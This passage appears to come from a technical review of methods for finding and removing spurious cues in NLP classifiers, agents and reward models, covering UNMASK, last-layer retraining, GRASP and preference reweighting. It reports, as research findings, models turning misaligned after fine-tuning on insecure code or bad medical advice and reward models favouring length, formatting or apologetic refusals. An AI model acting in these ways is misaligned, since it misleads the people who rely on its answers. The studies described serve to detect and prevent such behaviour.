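The cue's reliability also mattered. With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, needless searches on the harder problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but didn't rise at 70%. BERT, by contrast, learned to use a digit planted in MNLI that matched the correct label only 60% of the time. The agent trained for just 30 steps, so it's unclear whether searches would still not rise at 70% in a longer run.

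To stop the needless searches, Yang and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. Each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, so a correct answer with one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. Cue-driven searching on mathematics problems fell to almost zero, with no loss of accuracy. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, but the judge must correctly identify when a tool is needed. This is easy for a web search on an arithmetic problem and much harder when it is unclear whether a search would help.

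## Finding the cue automatically before removing it

Most label-free methods don't identify the cue, so it is hard to check whether they discouraged reliance on the right feature. *UNMASK*, a system that Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, uses a language model to name possible cues and tests each one before using it to retrain a classifier.

### Proposing patterns and checking them against the labels

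The search starts with 5,000 MNLI training pairs without their labels. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40 and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a one-line Python expression that is true or false for any sentence pair. The prompt includes a definition of the task and an instruction to propose patterns that a correct solution wouldn't need. Training data alone can't identify which features are spurious, so the search relies on GPT-4o's knowledge of the task.

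This produced 625 candidates. One of them is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "not", "never" and "didn't". Removing near-identical descriptions left 395 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each expression matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote those that didn't. This left 301 candidates, and merging those that were similar and true of mostly the same pairs reduced the number to 172.

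The negation expression survived, but it is case-sensitive and splits text only at spaces, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence and "not" before a comma. It also omits "nobody".

The next stage measures how strongly each pattern goes with a label. In the 30% of pairs held out for validation, negation occurs in 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of the hypotheses with negation are contradictions. Since the labels are equally common, this works out to about 158 of 500 contradictions and 139 of the 1,000 other pairs. The *odds ratio* compares the two groups:

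$$\frac{158/342}{139/861} \approx 2.86.$$

A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant association with a label in both the discovery data and the held-out data. The system also drops patterns that occur in over 90% of a label's examples, because these may be part of what the label means. It then keeps the ten best patterns, scored by odds ratio, how many of the label's examples they cover, and how often they predict the label correctly. Three of the ten measure word overlap, six involve negation or words like "always", and one, a hypothesis much longer than its premise, is associated with the neutral label.

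### Testing whether the classifier uses the pattern

A classifier may ignore a cue in its training data. As a quick check, the system tests whether the classifier calls non-contradictory pairs with negation contradictions more often than it does pairs without negation. All ten patterns passed the equivalent check with both BERT and RoBERTa.

A stricter test removes the pattern. GPT-4o edits a pair until the expression is false and is told to keep the label the same. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without seeing the intended label, and the system rejects the edit if the labels differ. In one pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas, and the hypothesis contradicts this on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis is that the temples cannot be pagodas because the style is unknown, which still contradicts the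 premise.

The system counts a pattern as used by the classifier if such edits lower the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Across 421 edited pairs testing negation, BERT's predicted probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 points.

The edits often change more than the target pattern. In the Nepal example, GPT-4o also deleted "all" twice from the premise and removed four of the ten patterns at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. But the edited hypothesis still contains "cannot" and "unknown", and if BERT also treats those words as signs of contradiction, the drop understates BERT's reliance on negation. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the label. Some of the other six weakened the claim,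 for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The edits had the largest effect on pairs that share more than two words, lowering BERT's probability for entailment by 15 points. The one pattern that neither model appeared to use combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It has the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but it is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The edits lowered the probability for contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, and the test had only 27 edited pairs and, by their own calculation, only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

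### Retraining only the last layer

Each confirmed pattern also divides the training data into groups without manual labelling. For negation, this gives six groups like those of Sagawa and colleagues. The system draws equal numbers of examples from each group, does the same for the other patterns, and pools the samples. Methods that normally need bias labels can then use these groups.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) present one such method, *deep feature reweighting*, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They argue that standard training often teaches a network the intended features, but that its last layer gives the cue too much weight. As evidence, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images that included mismatched backgrounds,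 but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network can therefore represent a feature it hardly uses in its answers, which qualifies the earlier findings on simplicity bias.

The method trains a network in the standard way, discards the last layer, and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. With BERT, this raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. It worked less well when the cue was both perfectly reliable and far simpler than the intended feature. The balanced set normally comes from validation data with group labels, but UNMASK's patterns replace those labels.

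### Results on HANS and CivilComments

The table compares several ways of using the patterns, with averages over three runs. In the product of experts, the biased model's only input is which patterns are present. The weighted version also gives more weight to examples with rare combinations of pattern and label.

| Training | HANS, BERT (%) | HANS, RoBERTa (%) | MNLI worst group, BERT (%) | CivilComments worst group, BERT (%) | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa (%) |
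|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4 | 74.5 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer retrained | – | – | 37.9 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole model retrained on the groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts, weighted | 65.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 61.8 |

On HANS, the weighted product of experts raised BERT's average accuracy on non-entailed items from 5% to 37%. Its accuracy on entailed items works out to about 93%, down from 99%, so the gain doesn't come mainly from rejecting entailment more often. MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. Overall HANS accuracy rose 12.6 points to 65.0%, but the baseline was unusually low, and Clark and colleagues reached 67.9% with hand-made overlap features.

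For CivilComments, the search reduced 1,695 candidates to ten patterns. Six of them name groups of people and together cover all eight identities annotated in the dataset except male and female. Retraining BERT's last layer using nine of the patterns worked about as well as using hand-made labels, reaching 71.8% compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached. Their gain was larger, at 14.5 points compared with 12.9, because their standard model started lower.

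Simpler ways of finding cues did less well with the same retraining. The ten single words most associated with a label were all insults, and groups based on them gave 64.8%. Filtering single words with UNMASK's statistical filter raised this to 68.2%, and using GPT-4o's patterns without the filter gave 65.1%.

Retraining the last layer was best on CivilComments but made BERT much worse on MNLI's worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that it worked on CivilComments because identity mentions are concentrated in toxic comments, and BERT's internal vectors already separate toxic comments from the rest. MNLI's cues are spread over three labels and often depend on how two sentences relate, so a new last layer may be too simple to correct them. This can't be the whole explanation, since Kirichenko and colleagues improved results on MNLI's worst group by retraining only the last layer. They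 balanced the data for negation alone, whereas UNMASK pools groups for nine patterns. Fitting the new layer was also unstable. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original recipe more closely, BERT's MNLI accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% over three runs.

Product of experts has a different problem on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 69.3% when the biased model used single words, more than three points higher than when it used UNMASK's patterns. Compared with the average of the approaches that need less compute, UNMASK's patterns made the main model more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities. Training against identity mentions apparently made the main model less likely to label comments about these groups as toxic.

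### Sentiment words and other limits

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the system to two sets of film reviews. The system found ten patterns in each set, such as reviews containing "superb" or "excellent", with an average odds ratio of about five. Only five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other had enough examples for the editing test, which confirmed none of them. The edits changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words express the label itself. The edits also had to keep the review's sentiment, so BERT could presumably rely on the rest of the text.

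The editing test shows whether a model uses a pattern, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate evidence. On CivilComments, the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which the system counted as a shortcut even though an insult is a valid reason to label a comment toxic.

A short expression can't capture every cue. Ravuru and Srivastava mention topic and writing style as exceptions, and this search would probably miss the texts rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. GPT-4o was also probably trained on papers about the known cues in MNLI, so finding them is weak evidence of how well it would do on an unfamiliar dataset. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed nine of the same ten patterns, but it may have been trained on the same papers.

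### Edits that change the label

UNMASK's edits remove a cue and keep the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes does the reverse and uses the edited pairs for training. The method first ranks word pairs $w$ for each label $l$ by

$$\log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, which gives it a score of about 8.2. The phrase "in the" is far more common but barely predicts contradiction, so it scores about 2.4.

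A language model then edits the premise until the label changes, without changing the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it rewrites a premise about two boys on a trampoline so that they are indoors, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. The same hypothesis now occurs with two different labels. Jaimes trained a small model, ELECTRA, on 14,631 such edits and their originals, together with a fresh sample of ordinary SNLI data in each epoch. The share of pairs on which it got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from 89.4% to 88.4%, or to 84.1% when the ordinary data was left out of training. The test pairs came from the same procedure and targeted the same kind of cue, so they don't show whether the model became more robust to other kinds.

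### Finding an unintended factor in the weights

Some unwanted features, such as a political slant, run through an entire dataset and can't be reduced to a list of words. GRASP, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, finds such a factor in the weights of a fine-tuned model. It uses LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small update $\Delta W$ for each. The method has three stages:

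1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
2. For each update, find the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ that make $u^\top \Delta W v$ as large as possible. These are the top singular vectors, and $uv^\top$ is the strongest single direction in the update.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune the original model again, this time removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top.$$

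For example, if $u$ and $v$ are both $(1,0)$, the last step sets the top left entry of a two-by-two gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The model keeps whatever it learned along this direction before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

This works only if the strongest direction belongs to the unwanted factor. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it approximately does under three conditions. The factor must push the weights the same way in every example. The task must be varied, so that its own effect is spread over many directions. And the factor's push must be much stronger than the task's, which they expect when the original model has no reason to associate the two. If the factor's push is $R$ times as strong as the task's, and the task is spread evenly over $r$ directions, then with enough data the match between the direction found and the true one is at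 least

$$1-\frac{2}{R\sqrt r},$$

where 1 is a perfect match. With $R=5$ and $r=16$, this is 0.9. With $R=1$ and $r=4$ it is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The table gives results for three sets of fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on the code had 32 billion parameters, and the other two models had 1.5 billion each.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Standard | GRASP | Task score, standard | Task score, GRASP |
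|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Political lean on other topics (0 = left, 1 = right) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In the first two tests, the task is harmful, and a high score means the model still writes insecure code or bad medical advice when the prompt calls for it. The aim was to stop this behaviour from spreading to unrelated questions. On insecure code, a direction derived from labelled answers kept misaligned answers to 0.6% after one epoch, but the rate rose to 3.3% after two. With GRASP, it was zero after both two and three epochs.

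The political test is less convincing. Before fine-tuning, the model had a lean of 0.34 and scored 1.69 on financial content, better than either fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning made the financial advice worse, so this test can't show whether GRASP preserves a useful skill.

The conditions are also hard to verify. In the two smaller models, the strongest direction accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance in the updates, which is consistent with one dominant factor. But the numbers don't identify that factor, which on a narrow task could be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, so someone still has to decide whether it is unwanted.

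### Cues in preference data

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Reward models learn from preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one. Surface differences between the two can become cues. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

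Very few pairs may be enough to create such a preference. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment where, in 0.7% of the training pairs, the preferred response differed from the other only in using bold text. In another 1.4%, it differed only in using a list. The reward model could fit these pairs' labels only by learning the formatting, and after training it preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

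Ravuru and Srivastava ran the proposal and statistical stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its safety section, apologetic words were associated with the chosen response, with an odds ratio of 25.5. For refusals of requests about personal information, the ratio was 161. In another section, responses with over 300 words or more than three bullet points were more often rejected, the opposite of the usual preference for length. In mathematics, offering to help solve the problem "step by step" predicted the chosen response.

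They did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. Some of the patterns may also reflect good answers, because refusing to reveal personal information is often right. A reward model would be taking a shortcut if it rewarded the apology whether or not the request was harmful.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use edits to test reward models. A language model names a behaviour that may explain why one response scored higher than another. They then add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one reward model, both scores moved as predicted for 36% of the explanations from GPT-4o and 48% of those from a small model trained on the results of such tests. To reduce a confirmed bias, they add the behaviour to rejected responses and continue training the reward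 model on the resulting pairs.

### Reweighting preference pairs

Wang and colleagues instead change the weight of each training pair. They target RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, both responses have the same style in the Normal part, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the Hard part.

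They first train a reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its weights. If the versions that do worse on a particular training pair also tend to do worse on the Hard part, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The estimated effect of training pair $j$ on the loss $\phi_i$ for benchmark part $i$ is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. They then compute the weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and retrain the model with them.

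The table shows accuracy for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five runs. The last row uses separate targets for subjects such as code and mathematics.

| Training | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RM-Bench overall (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

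The standard model scored below 50% on the Hard part, so it usually preferred the more elaborate response even when that response was wrong. Reweighting raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0, leaving the overall score about the same. The model relies less on style but isn't better at recognising correct answers, since accuracy on the Normal part fell slightly. The same weights, without recalculation, also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

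This method needs no labels on training pairs, but it still relies on bias labels because the Easy and Hard parts of RM-Bench identify which response has the more elaborate style. RM-Bench supplies both the target and the main test, so the smaller changes on RewardBench 2 are a useful check.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias in a reward model shifts training pressure to others, much as BERT switched to the hidden cue in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments. It also cites earlier work in which two methods of suppressing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.
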